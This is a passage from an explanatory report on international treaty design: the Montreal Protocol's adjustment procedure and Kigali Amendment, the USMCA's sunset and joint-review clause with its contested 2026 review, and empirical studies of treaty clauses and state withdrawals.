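The parties acted before these dates. In London in June 1990, they agreed to end consumption by 2000, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same decision required them to consider a faster schedule in 1992. In Copenhagen that November, they replaced the London steps and brought the end date forward to 1996, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

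The table shows the CFC consumption that each version allowed an industrialised country, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | Protocol of 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
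| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A country that used 100 units in 1986 could have used 575 units between 1993 and 2000 under the original schedule, if it spread its use evenly within each year. The London schedule would have allowed it 345 units, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed 150. The London schedule was looser than the original at first, because it dropped the cut due in July 1993. The Protocol allows exceptions for uses that the parties agree are essential, such as asthma inhalers in the 1990s, and for limited production to supply developing countries.

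Adjustments took effect much sooner than amendments adopted at the same meetings. The dates in the table come from the Marine Mammal Commission, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* and the United Nations Treaty Series (1994).

| Meeting | Adjustment in force | Amendment in force |
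|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 |

This difference mattered for the deep cut in CFCs due in January 1994. If the parties had needed an amendment to change the CFC limits, and it had taken as long to enter into force as the one they adopted in Copenhagen, the new limit would have taken effect more than five months late, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

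### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Proposals to control HFCs under the Protocol began in 2009. China, India and several Gulf states resisted for years, partly because they thought HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. The parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019.

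The Kigali limits use a different scale, which converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. A tonne of HFC-134a, for example, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. Countries have to reduce their use on three main schedules:

| | Most industrialised countries | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Gulf states |
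|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut, to 90% | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final level | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Ratification has taken much longer than the entry into force suggests. The United States did not ratify until 2022, after the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, and by 2025 more than 30 parties to the Protocol still had not ratified it. Changing the HFC limits should be easier than introducing them was, because HFCs are now listed and the parties can adjust the limits under Article 2.9.

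### Leaving the Protocol

Under Article 19, a party can give notice of withdrawal, without stating a reason, once it has been subject to the freeze on CFCs for four years. The withdrawal takes effect a year later. The Protocol allows no reservations, so a party cannot stay in and exempt itself from one of the limits.

For an industrialised country that joined at the start, the freeze began in July 1989. It could therefore have given notice in July 1993 and left in July 1994, six months after the Copenhagen limit of 25 per cent became binding on it. Developing countries could delay the freeze by ten years, so on a literal reading most of them could not give notice until July 2003. A party can also leave by withdrawing from the Vienna ozone convention, which counts as withdrawing from its protocols. The same rule applies to the Paris Agreement and its parent convention.

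Finke found no withdrawal from either ozone treaty in a survey written in mid-2026. The Protocol's trade rules help explain this. Parties have had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the Protocol since 1990 and CFC exports to them since 1993. In 1991 they listed products, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, that they could no longer import from those countries if the products contained CFCs or halons, which are related chemicals used to fight fires. A country that left would gain little, because it would face these restrictions unless the parties found that it was still fully observing the limits.

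The trade rules also put pressure on countries that are slow to ratify amendments. If a party has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical, other parties must treat it as a non-party when they trade in that chemical. But under the Kigali Amendment, this rule does not take effect until 2033, so countries have less reason to ratify it quickly.

### Why the reviews had effect

The reviews helped the parties make specific decisions, such as whether to end the use of CFCs in 1996 instead of 2000. The panels could tell them how much more ozone the earlier date would save and whether industry could meet it. Many members of the technology panel worked for companies that used the chemicals, which exposed the panel to conflicts of interest but also gave it practical knowledge of which substitutes worked.

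Funding made the stricter limits acceptable to developing countries. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching away from the controlled substances. Contributions for 1993 were about $113 million. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have considered its case. Developing countries also kept the deadline of ten years after the end date agreed in London, so they had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

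Substitutes may have mattered most. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, before the Protocol was in force and before the first review. The London and Copenhagen decisions therefore partly followed changes already under way in industry. But DuPont had largely given up its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and the prospect of binding limits gave companies a reason to resume it. The treaty probably encouraged the development of substitutes, and the substitutes probably made the treaty easier to tighten.

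Progress in phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide used on crops such as strawberries, depended heavily on substitutes. The parties reviewed the pesticide under the same rules and agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it in 2005, except for uses the parties considered critical. American growers said they had no good alternative, and for that first year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank only gradually as alternatives improved.

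### Results and recent strain

UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2009) gives 1992 to 1994 as the peak for ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere and 2065 as the date by which the ozone layer was expected to return to its pre-industrial state. In its 2022 assessment, the Protocol's scientific panel used a less demanding benchmark, the 1980 level, and expected ozone to return to it by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the current limits.

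Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. A later study traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The parties learned of the violation from stations that measure the air around the world, rather than from a government report. Few other treaties have a check like this, since many violations, such as keeping a banned missile in storage, leave no trace in the atmosphere.

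Other problems come from the Protocol's definitions. Countries do not count chemicals that their factories use up in making other chemicals, and leaks from this exempt production probably explain rising emissions of several less common CFCs. The politics of HFCs have become more difficult. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed giving American companies more time to stop using HFCs in some equipment, though the United States remained a party to the Protocol.

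### Would the model work elsewhere?

The climate treaties are the closest comparison, because governments copied the ozone design. They agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and in 1997 added the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of industrialised countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. Kyoto had no procedure for adjusting its limits by majority vote, so the parties had to amend it to set targets for 2013 to 2020. That amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

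A procedure like Article 2.9 would have avoided that delay, but it would not have made fossil fuels as easy to replace as CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and relatively few companies made them. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits many times the cost, even if it acted alone. Few governments could expect the same from deep cuts in carbon dioxide. The United States, the largest user, therefore had much less reason to leave the ozone treaty than a climate treaty.

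An assessment every four years, followed by an adjustment that takes most of a year to enter into force, was fast enough for gases that stay in the atmosphere for decades. Finke, who adapts the two-stage model for an agreement on AI, points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI develops quickly and exponentially.

Some governments may also be unwilling to accept new obligations adopted by a vote at an international meeting. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court refused to treat a decision by the Protocol's parties on methyl bromide as binding American law, partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to such a meeting. The parties' decision concerned an exemption, whereas the Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding. Still, the case suggests that a treaty that relied more heavily on such votes could face a legal challenge in the United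 States.

Majority adjustment would be even harder to use in security treaties. Every party to the Montreal Protocol benefits from a thicker ozone layer, so a country that loses a vote over the speed of a phase-out still has good reason to stay. If the Washington treaty had allowed it, the other naval powers could have outvoted Japan over its ratio in the 1930s, but Japan wanted parity and would probably have left anyway. A majority can adjust a treaty only as far as the outvoted parties will accept without leaving.

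## The USMCA: a 16-year term with a joint review

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has governed most trade in North America since 1 July 2020, when it replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. Canadians call it CUSMA and Mexicans call it T-MEC. Any one of the three governments can block a change to the agreement or its renewal, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote that binds all of them. At the first joint review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the USMCA and the United States refused. The agreement remains in force but will end in July 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it.

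### Article 34.7 step by step

Under Article 34.7, in the agreement's last chapter (International Trade Administration, *Final Provisions*, 2023), the USMCA terminates 16 years after its entry into force unless each party confirms that it wants a new 16-year term. On the sixth anniversary of entry into force, the three countries' trade ministers meet as the Free Trade Commission to review how the agreement is working. A government that wants the commission to act can submit recommendations at least a month beforehand. As part of the review, each head of government states in writing whether their country wants another 16 years.

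If all three do, the extension is automatic and the next review follows within six years. If any does not, the agreement continues, but the commission must review it every year for the rest of the term. The governments can also extend the agreement between reviews, at any time before it expires, if all three heads of government confirm in writing.

The article does not clearly state when the additional 16 years begin. Mondaq's *USTR Announces USMCA Review Public Hearing and Comment Opportunities* counts them from the renewal, so an agreement renewed in 2026 would run until 2042. *USMCA Review 2026*, by Marroquín Bitar, Wayne and Hernandez-Roy, gives the same year. However, "extended for another 16 years" could also mean 16 years added to the 2036 expiry date, which would give 2052. The table uses 2042.

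| Date | If all three agree in 2026 | If one declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2020 | Agreement enters into force | Agreement enters into force |
| 1 July 2026 | First joint review, new 16-year term | First joint review, original term continues |
| 2027 to 2031 | No joint review required | Review every year |
| 2032 | Second joint review, with a chance to extend again | Review every year |
| 2033 to 2035 | No joint review required | Review every year |
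| 1 July 2036 | Agreement continues until 2042 | Agreement ends, unless all three have agreed to extend it |

On this reading, if the governments renewed the agreement at every six-year review, it would always have at least ten years left. A refusal at the first review therefore has no effect on the agreement's rules for ten years.

A party can leave much sooner by withdrawing under Article 34.6, which requires six months' written notice but no reason or review. The agreement then stays in force between the other two. If a party instead refuses to renew, the agreement can eventually expire for all three.

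The parties can change the agreement's rules after a review only by amendment, which all three must accept in writing and approve under their own laws.

### From five years to sixteen

During the negotiations to replace NAFTA, the first Trump administration proposed that the new agreement expire after five years unless all three countries agreed to continue it, according to *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) quotes an American trade official who defended the idea at a Senate hearing in November 2017. The official argued that an end date would stop agreements from becoming outdated, and that getting countries to work on them took considerable political pressure.

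Canada and Mexico objected that companies would be reluctant to invest if the agreement might end after five years. Much of American business agreed with them, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026). Some members of Congress shared this concern, and some also questioned whether the clause would bypass their authority over trade agreements. The three governments settled on a 16-year term with a review after six years, the first such clause in an American free trade agreement.

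Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative at the time, told Congress that the review allowed more oversight than "eternal" trade agreements. NAFTA's history gives his argument some support. Brookings notes that after NAFTA's contentious ratification, Congress paid it little attention except when disputes arose, but criticism of it remained common in American elections. By 2016 both main presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it.

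Without the compromise, the original five-year clause would have ended the USMCA on 1 July 2025 unless all three governments agreed to continue it. If the second Trump government had taken the same position then as it did a year later, the agreement would already have ended.

### The first joint review

In December 2025, well before the review, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told two congressional committees that the agreement's shortcomings ruled out a "rubberstamp" of another term. Some members had expected a written report, but Greer replied that the law did not require one. He said he would publish his opening statement, which is on the website of his office, USTR.

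Greer wanted to discuss the rules of origin, which determine how much of a product must come from North America to cross borders duty-free. His complaints about Canada concerned dairy, digital services and provincial bans on American alcohol. He raised agriculture, labour and energy with Mexico.

The United States negotiated with its partners separately. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), it held two rounds of talks with Mexico in May and June 2026 but had not begun detailed negotiations with Canada by the time of the review. In early June, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Canada had asked for a 16-year renewal and parallel talks on American tariffs. Canada's main concern was the tariffs on its steel, aluminium, cars and lumber.

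The three ministers met by video on 1 July. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) announced that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", and cited the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits with both partners. The Reuters report *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (Lawder, 2026) adds that the Trump administration wanted to bring manufacturing jobs back to the United States.

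In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister LeBlanc following trilateral CUSMA joint review meeting* (2026), Canadian minister Dominic LeBlanc repeated his government's support for renewal. Mexico also supported another 16-year term. Its economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, accepted annual reviews and said that Mexico was "in no rush".

### Tariffs and talks since July

Relations between the United States and Canada deteriorated within weeks. On 20 July President Trump signed proclamations adding a 50 per cent duty to certain Canadian goods, including wine and cement. According to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026), he acted under a 1930 law aimed at countries that discriminate against American trade, and the duty applies even to goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA. Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*,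 puts the value of the affected goods at about $20 billion.

Talks with Canada collapsed around 21 August, and the duties took effect the next day. Greer said Canada had walked away from a nearly finished deal. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed last-minute American demands that would have restricted Canada's trade agreements with other countries. Trump then threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027.

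The talks with Mexico went better. On 27 November President Claudia Sheinbaum said her government had resolved about 90 American complaints about trade barriers other than tariffs, such as licences and copyright enforcement. The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026) notes that no American official had commented on the list. Sheinbaum said Mexico had rejected some requests because they touched on its sovereignty, and that the wider talks were still open.

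On 2 October, the American government opened a public consultation for the next review, and it will accept comments until 12 January 2027 (Schwesig and Scharf, 2026, *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*). American law requires Greer's office to report to Congress at least 70 days before each annual review. If the next review takes place on 1 July 2027, the report will be due by 22 April.

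By early December the USMCA had still not been extended, and the three governments were discussing an interim deal. Greer had said in November that the United States and Canada were "fairly close on finding a landing zone", though he objected to Canada's decision to admit more Chinese electric cars, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns* (2026). Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, hoped that the American midterm elections, in which voters were worried about prices, would make the White House more receptive. She did not expect a deal before the G20 summit in Florida later in December, and Trump had not yet ordered the new car tariffs, according to CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026). But Greer thought the summit could produce an interim agreement among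 all three countries, as EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported on 3 December.

### How governments revise trade agreements

Supporters of the review clause argue that it lets governments correct an agreement before discontent ends it. The wider record of trade agreements gives them some support, because governments revise these agreements often and usually to open markets further. Of 310 trade agreements signed between 2000 and 2017, governments have revised 77 at least once, on average a little under seven years after signing. They made 147 revisions in all:

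| Result of the revision | Number |
|---|---|
| Better market access in areas already covered | 59 |
| Administrative changes, such as new product codes | 46 |
| New subjects, such as services or investment | 23 |
| Better access and new subjects together | 10 |
| Less market access | 4 |
| Mixed results or side agreements | 5 |

The average fits the USMCA's six-year review quite well. Trade between the partners tended to grow after a revision, especially one that improved market access. Recessions and growing trade imbalances did not make revisions more likely, which counts against the common view that governments reopen agreements mainly to go back on them. By contrast, governments usually revise investment treaties when they are dissatisfied with them, often after an investor has brought a case against the government.

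Australia and New Zealand offer a good example of a planned review. When they negotiated their free trade agreement in the early 1980s, they postponed difficult subjects such as services and provided for a later review. At that review, in 1988, the two governments overrode business opposition to their plans and liberalised trade further.

However, countries that revise their agreements tend to have good relations. Partners revised their agreements sooner if their votes at the United Nations had become more similar or if they shared a language. Some of the growth in trade after revisions may therefore reflect good relations rather than the revisions. The figures also include small technical changes and unscheduled revisions. They suggest that reviews are useful between friendly governments, but not that reviews work only if an agreement has an end date.

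The USMCA's first review took place in much worse conditions. Brookings considers it a procedural success because the ministers met as planned and the US government held the required consultations. But it argues that the governments missed an opportunity to update the rules on subjects such as digital trade, artificial intelligence and critical minerals, because disputes over tariffs, migration and fentanyl dominated the discussion. Article 34.7 does not limit the subjects a party may raise, so it could not keep these disputes out.

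Mexico's talks are the best evidence so far that the review can correct problems. If Sheinbaum's account is accurate, the review has helped to settle a long list of American complaints while the agreement stayed in force. But the tariffs that Canada most wanted to discuss remain, and the United States imposed them under its own laws, outside the USMCA.

### Repeated leverage for the strongest party

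All three governments have the same right to refuse an extension, but the United States can use it more easily because Canada and Mexico send most of their exports there. At each annual review, it can ask for concessions in return for agreeing to an extension, a form of the hold-up problem that economists associate with fixed terms. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) suggests that the United States could use the reviews to demand concessions on digital trade, for example.

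The United States also lost little by refusing. It keeps every benefit of the agreement until 2036, after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Canada and Mexico had already offered to renew, so they could not pressure Washington by threatening to withhold their consent.

But American leverage probably comes mainly from tariffs and the threat of withdrawal rather than from the review clause. The United States imposed tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods in 2025, before the review, and the 50 per cent duties rest on a law from 1930. Trump's deadline of 1 January 2027 is unrelated to the review calendar. The United States could also threaten to withdraw on six months' notice even if it had agreed to a new term. Article 34.7 gave it one more formal occasion to make demands.

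The long gap between a refusal to extend the agreement and its expiry also protects Canada and Mexico. The United States will elect a president in 2028 and 2032, and either winner could extend the agreement by confirming in writing, if Canada and Mexico still wanted it. By contrast, the New START limits lapsed within five months of a Russian offer that the United States left unanswered.

### The effect on investment

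Canada and Mexico originally objected that the sunset clause would discourage investment. Economists have found that uncertainty over the renegotiation of NAFTA and over Britain's departure from the European Union was associated with less trade and investment. In both cases, however, companies faced more immediate changes than an expiry ten years away.

Trade in goods and services has grown by nearly 39 per cent since the USMCA entered into force, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Review of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. The clause did not prevent that growth, though inflation and the recovery from the pandemic may explain part of it. The figure also mostly covers years when companies could still expect a renewal in 2026. Legal 500 predicts that companies may now hesitate to invest. Even when investment figures for the period are available, the effect of the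 refusal will be difficult to separate from that of the tariffs that followed it.

The refusal matters most for projects that take a long time to pay off. Suppose a car company opens a factory in Mexico in July 2028 and needs twelve years of duty-free sales to the United States to recover its costs. The present term would give it eight. A renewal in 2026 would have given it fourteen, but only if no party withdrew and the United States imposed no new tariffs outside the agreement. Canadian exporters whose goods met every USMCA requirement still had to pay the 50 per cent duty in August, so a company planning such a factory has reason to worry about new tariffs as well as the date in Article 34.7.

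## What large samples of treaties and withdrawals show

Most of the treaties described so far are famous because a government left them or let them expire, so they may not be typical. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, almost 200,000 international agreements and updates to agreements were in force by about 2015. Researchers have studied this larger group by reading random samples of treaty texts and counting governments' withdrawal notices. They have found that end dates and exit clauses are common, but that states rarely use the right to leave while others stay. It is much harder to tell from their figures which clause works best.

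### Clauses in a random sample

Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register of treaties. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and include bilateral and multilateral agreements. For each agreement, she recorded the provisions on duration, withdrawal, escape, monitoring, disputes and punishment, including details such as the length of the notice period and whether a party needs approval to use an escape clause.

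In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of the same book, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 per cent of the agreements have a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. The sample size makes these figures approximate, and the true share of agreements with a withdrawal clause is probably between 64 and 76 per cent.

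Most agreements in the sample have a fixed term, including more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos points out that this seems to contradict a common view in her field, that states make their promises credible by limiting their own freedom to act later.

By this standard, the USMCA's end date is ordinary for an economic agreement. Almost half of environmental agreements have no end date, like the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The security treaties are less typical. The Washington Naval Treaty, New START, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty all let a single party withdraw, whereas more than half of the security agreements in the random sample that Helfer cites had no exit clause. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are also unusual because they left monitoring to the two governments. In Koremenos's sample,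 63 per cent of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation, as the NPT does with the IAEA.

These percentages are the share of treaties that contain a given clause. They aren't weighted by importance, so a minor investment agreement counts as much as the NPT.

### Testing the theory

In 2005 Koremenos used a random sample covering the same four subjects to test her model of the fixed term as insurance. The results supported the model's predictions about uncertainty, risk and cost, and she concludes that states design their agreements systematically and with some sophistication. But the test depends on how accurately researchers can infer a government's uncertainty when it signed from the subject of the agreement and the circumstances of the parties, because they cannot observe that uncertainty directly.

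Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed this work and found that earlier agreements between the same states also shape the terms of a new one. This complicates the theory, which explains each agreement by the problem it is meant to solve. Two governments signing their tenth agreement already know a good deal about each other and may need less protection than governments signing their first. They may also copy a clause from the ninth. In either case, a researcher who treats the new agreement as independent of earlier ones will overestimate how closely its terms fit the current problem.

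Other studies examine how long a state has to stay in a treaty. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, look at treaties that address a *commitment problem*, where a state has reason to make a promise now and break it later. According to the summary of their argument in Huikuri and Shim's *Never Let Me Go* (2024), these treaties are more likely to have long waiting periods because a party that leaves early reduces what the others gain from staying.

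Huikuri and Shim studied why the same government accepts an easy exit with one partner but insists on a difficult one with another, even in treaties on the same subject. They coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country that invest in the other. For each treaty, they calculated an *effective commitment period*, the number of years it would stay in force if a party moved to end it the day after ratification.

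Some investment treaties allow termination at any time, while others bar it for an initial period of five years to several decades. The strictest allow it only during a set window and renew automatically if neither party gives notice then. For example, if a treaty runs for ten years and renews for another ten unless a party gives notice during the tenth year, a government elected in the eleventh year would have to wait almost a decade to leave.

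Countries that export capital, which usually have more influence over the text, face a dilemma. They want to bind the country that receives the investment, but the clause binds them too, and their own future governments may want to regulate foreign companies. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, for example, led to a costly investment dispute. Huikuri and Shim expect this dilemma to be strongest for democracies. They also expect a democratic exporter to insist on a longer commitment when the other government is autocratic, because fewer domestic institutions prevent that government from seizing property.

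Their results fit this prediction. The less democratic the importing country, the longer the commitment period, even after they allow for the flexibility of the rest of the treaty, changes over time and the possibility that their sample of treaties is unrepresentative. They find no such effect when the exporter is an autocracy. The study is a good reason to think that the clause depends on the parties' domestic politics as well as on the problem. However, it covers only one kind of treaty, in which the stronger party can often choose the terms.

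### How often states leave

Counts of withdrawals differ, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, studies how withdrawal affects later cooperation, and its working-paper version includes a newer count that runs to 2010. The last column of the table shows withdrawals divided by ratifications.

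| Count | Period | Withdrawals | Ratifications | Withdrawals per 100 ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, all withdrawals | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 | 4.8 |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 74,255 | 1.9 |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits only | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 | 0.8 |

Schmidt's lowest figure covers only *unilateral exits*, in which one state leaves and the others remain bound. It excludes 858 withdrawals, most of which states coordinated or made because of another legal change. For example, Greece left several economic agreements when it joined the European Economic Community in 1981, because the Community already belonged to them. A country that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves up to nine older agreements. Helfer's count includes withdrawals of this kind.

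The two totals for all withdrawals are close, but the rates differ because Schmidt has more than twice as many ratifications. He counts every act by which a state becomes bound, including accession, succession and acceptance of an amendment, which probably explains much of the gap. The better estimate of how often a state abandons its partners is 0.8 per cent. This is a total for 66 years, not an annual rate, and many of the ratifications were recent, so those states had had little time to withdraw.

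Withdrawals look more common when counted by treaty instead of by ratification. Helfer found that 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost at least one member through withdrawal. Among those concluded in the first five years after the war, the share was 14 per cent. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, which explains some of the difference, but Helfer suggests that treaties may also have a "shelf life" after which states abandon them as outdated. He also infers from the small number of treaties affected that a few turned out badly for many members at once. That is plausible, although his 1,547 withdrawals include some from treaties concluded between 1900 and 1945, which are not among the 191.

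A treaty's subject matters as well. Schmidt identifies 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. The table compares these cases with the number of treaties on each subject. Some treaties belong to more than one subject.

| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5 |
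| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7 |

Labour conventions may account for the surprisingly high figure for human rights. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (Bang-Jensen, 2022) treats labour as a separate subject and finds that states leave economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than those on security or on physical integrity rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Its total of more than 4,800 withdrawals is much higher than the others, but the study covers a century, from 1919 to 2019.

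Bang-Jensen also finds that the countries most prone to leaving treaties, even in proportion to the number they have joined, are often those most invested in cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. One explanation is that some states leave because their own standards are higher than the treaty's. Early labour conventions restricted the jobs that women could do, supposedly to protect them, and states with stronger rights for women and workers were more likely to withdraw. She calls such exits principled. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves to avoid facing consequences for breaking the treaty. Burundi, for example, left the International Criminal Court after coming into conflict with it.

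Helfer's and Schmidt's figures cover only multilateral treaties. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations of investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, of which India made 75, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21. This is about 7 for every 100 treaties they coded, or 3.5 for every 100 memberships, since each treaty has two parties. The comparison with Schmidt's 0.8 is rough, but it suggests that states leave investment treaties considerably more often than multilateral ones.

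These counts include very few of the events in the earlier sections. The ABM and INF treaties were bilateral, Japan gave notice in 1934, and the American exits from the Paris Agreement came after 2010. New START would not have counted anyway, because it lapsed. The counts therefore show that the famous exits are rare, but they do not test the conclusions drawn from those cases.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

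These counts are too old to include a cluster of withdrawals in the last two years. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Their withdrawals, the first from the convention, took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the required six months' notice.

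Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the convention, a state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and other parties objected that the text does not allow this. Like Russia's suspension of New START, the move shows that a government may look for another way out of a treaty when the exit clause does not suit it.

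The United States has withdrawn from more international bodies than any other country in this period. Besides its exits from the climate agreements, it left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system.

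Schmidt counts an average of fewer than nine unilateral exits a year, so the five departures from the mine-ban convention alone would make up more than half of a normal year's total. The 66 bodies on Trump's list would equal more than seven years of exits if each counted as a treaty, but many do not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has no treaty of its own that a state could denounce, so leaving it means ending American participation and funding.

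The change is clearest for security treaties. If several states leave a treaty in the first year of any withdrawal, Schmidt counts each as a first exit, so the mine-ban convention would add five to the nine recorded over 66 years. Yet the convention still has about 160 parties, and the five that left share an obvious reason for leaving. Bang-Jensen finds that exits peaked during earlier periods of global change, including decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. The present cluster may be another such peak, but two years is too short to establish a trend.

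A treaty or organisation can survive a prominent state's exit. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's end, while the departure of a dominant regional power can lead to reform or make the organisation more resilient. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty, although it hinders negotiations with the departing state elsewhere. In May 2025, four months after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal from WHO, the organisation's members agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20 per cent. They had been planning increases since 2022, so the exit was at most part of the reason.

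### What leaving costs the state that leaves

Many governments assume that a state that lawfully leaves a treaty loses little beyond the benefits of the treaty itself. Schmidt tests this by examining what other states do afterwards. For each year, he counts the treaties another state ratifies that the departing state has already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States for that year is four.

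He then compares states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with states that did not, before and after the exit. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. In his simplified illustration, members join an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. Members would probably have had the same fall of 0.5 without the exit, so the exit accounts for only the remaining 0.5.

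Schmidt matches each member with up to five non-members that have similar levels of trade, democracy, power and past cooperation with the departing state. He limits the main analysis to the 222 first exits, because one departure makes others more likely and states might react in advance to the later ones. Over the seven years from the exit, members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than the matched non-members do, a figure Schmidt also gives in the published article.

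The effect is moderate. An average treaty in the data has about 25 members. At their earlier pace, these members would together have made 368 ratifications over those seven years. Schmidt's estimate implies that they made 339, or 29 fewer. The drop is larger when a major power leaves, and when the treaty has many members or founded an international organisation.

Two other explanations could account for the fall in cooperation after an exit. One is that relations had already deteriorated and the exit was only a symptom. In that case, cooperation should have fallen beforehand, but when Schmidt repeats the test as if each exit had happened two years earlier, he finds no such fall in the main analysis. The other is that states simply learned that the departing government was unreliable. Because withdrawals are public, non-members should then have reacted as well, but they did not. Schmidt concludes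 that states respond to what they experience directly, both the broken commitment and the material losses it causes.

The first check is less reassuring for environmental and human rights treaties, because a departing state's partners seem to have become less willing to join economic and security treaties with it even before it left. Schmidt's method also cannot rule out hidden differences between members and non-members, such as how much each valued the abandoned treaty.

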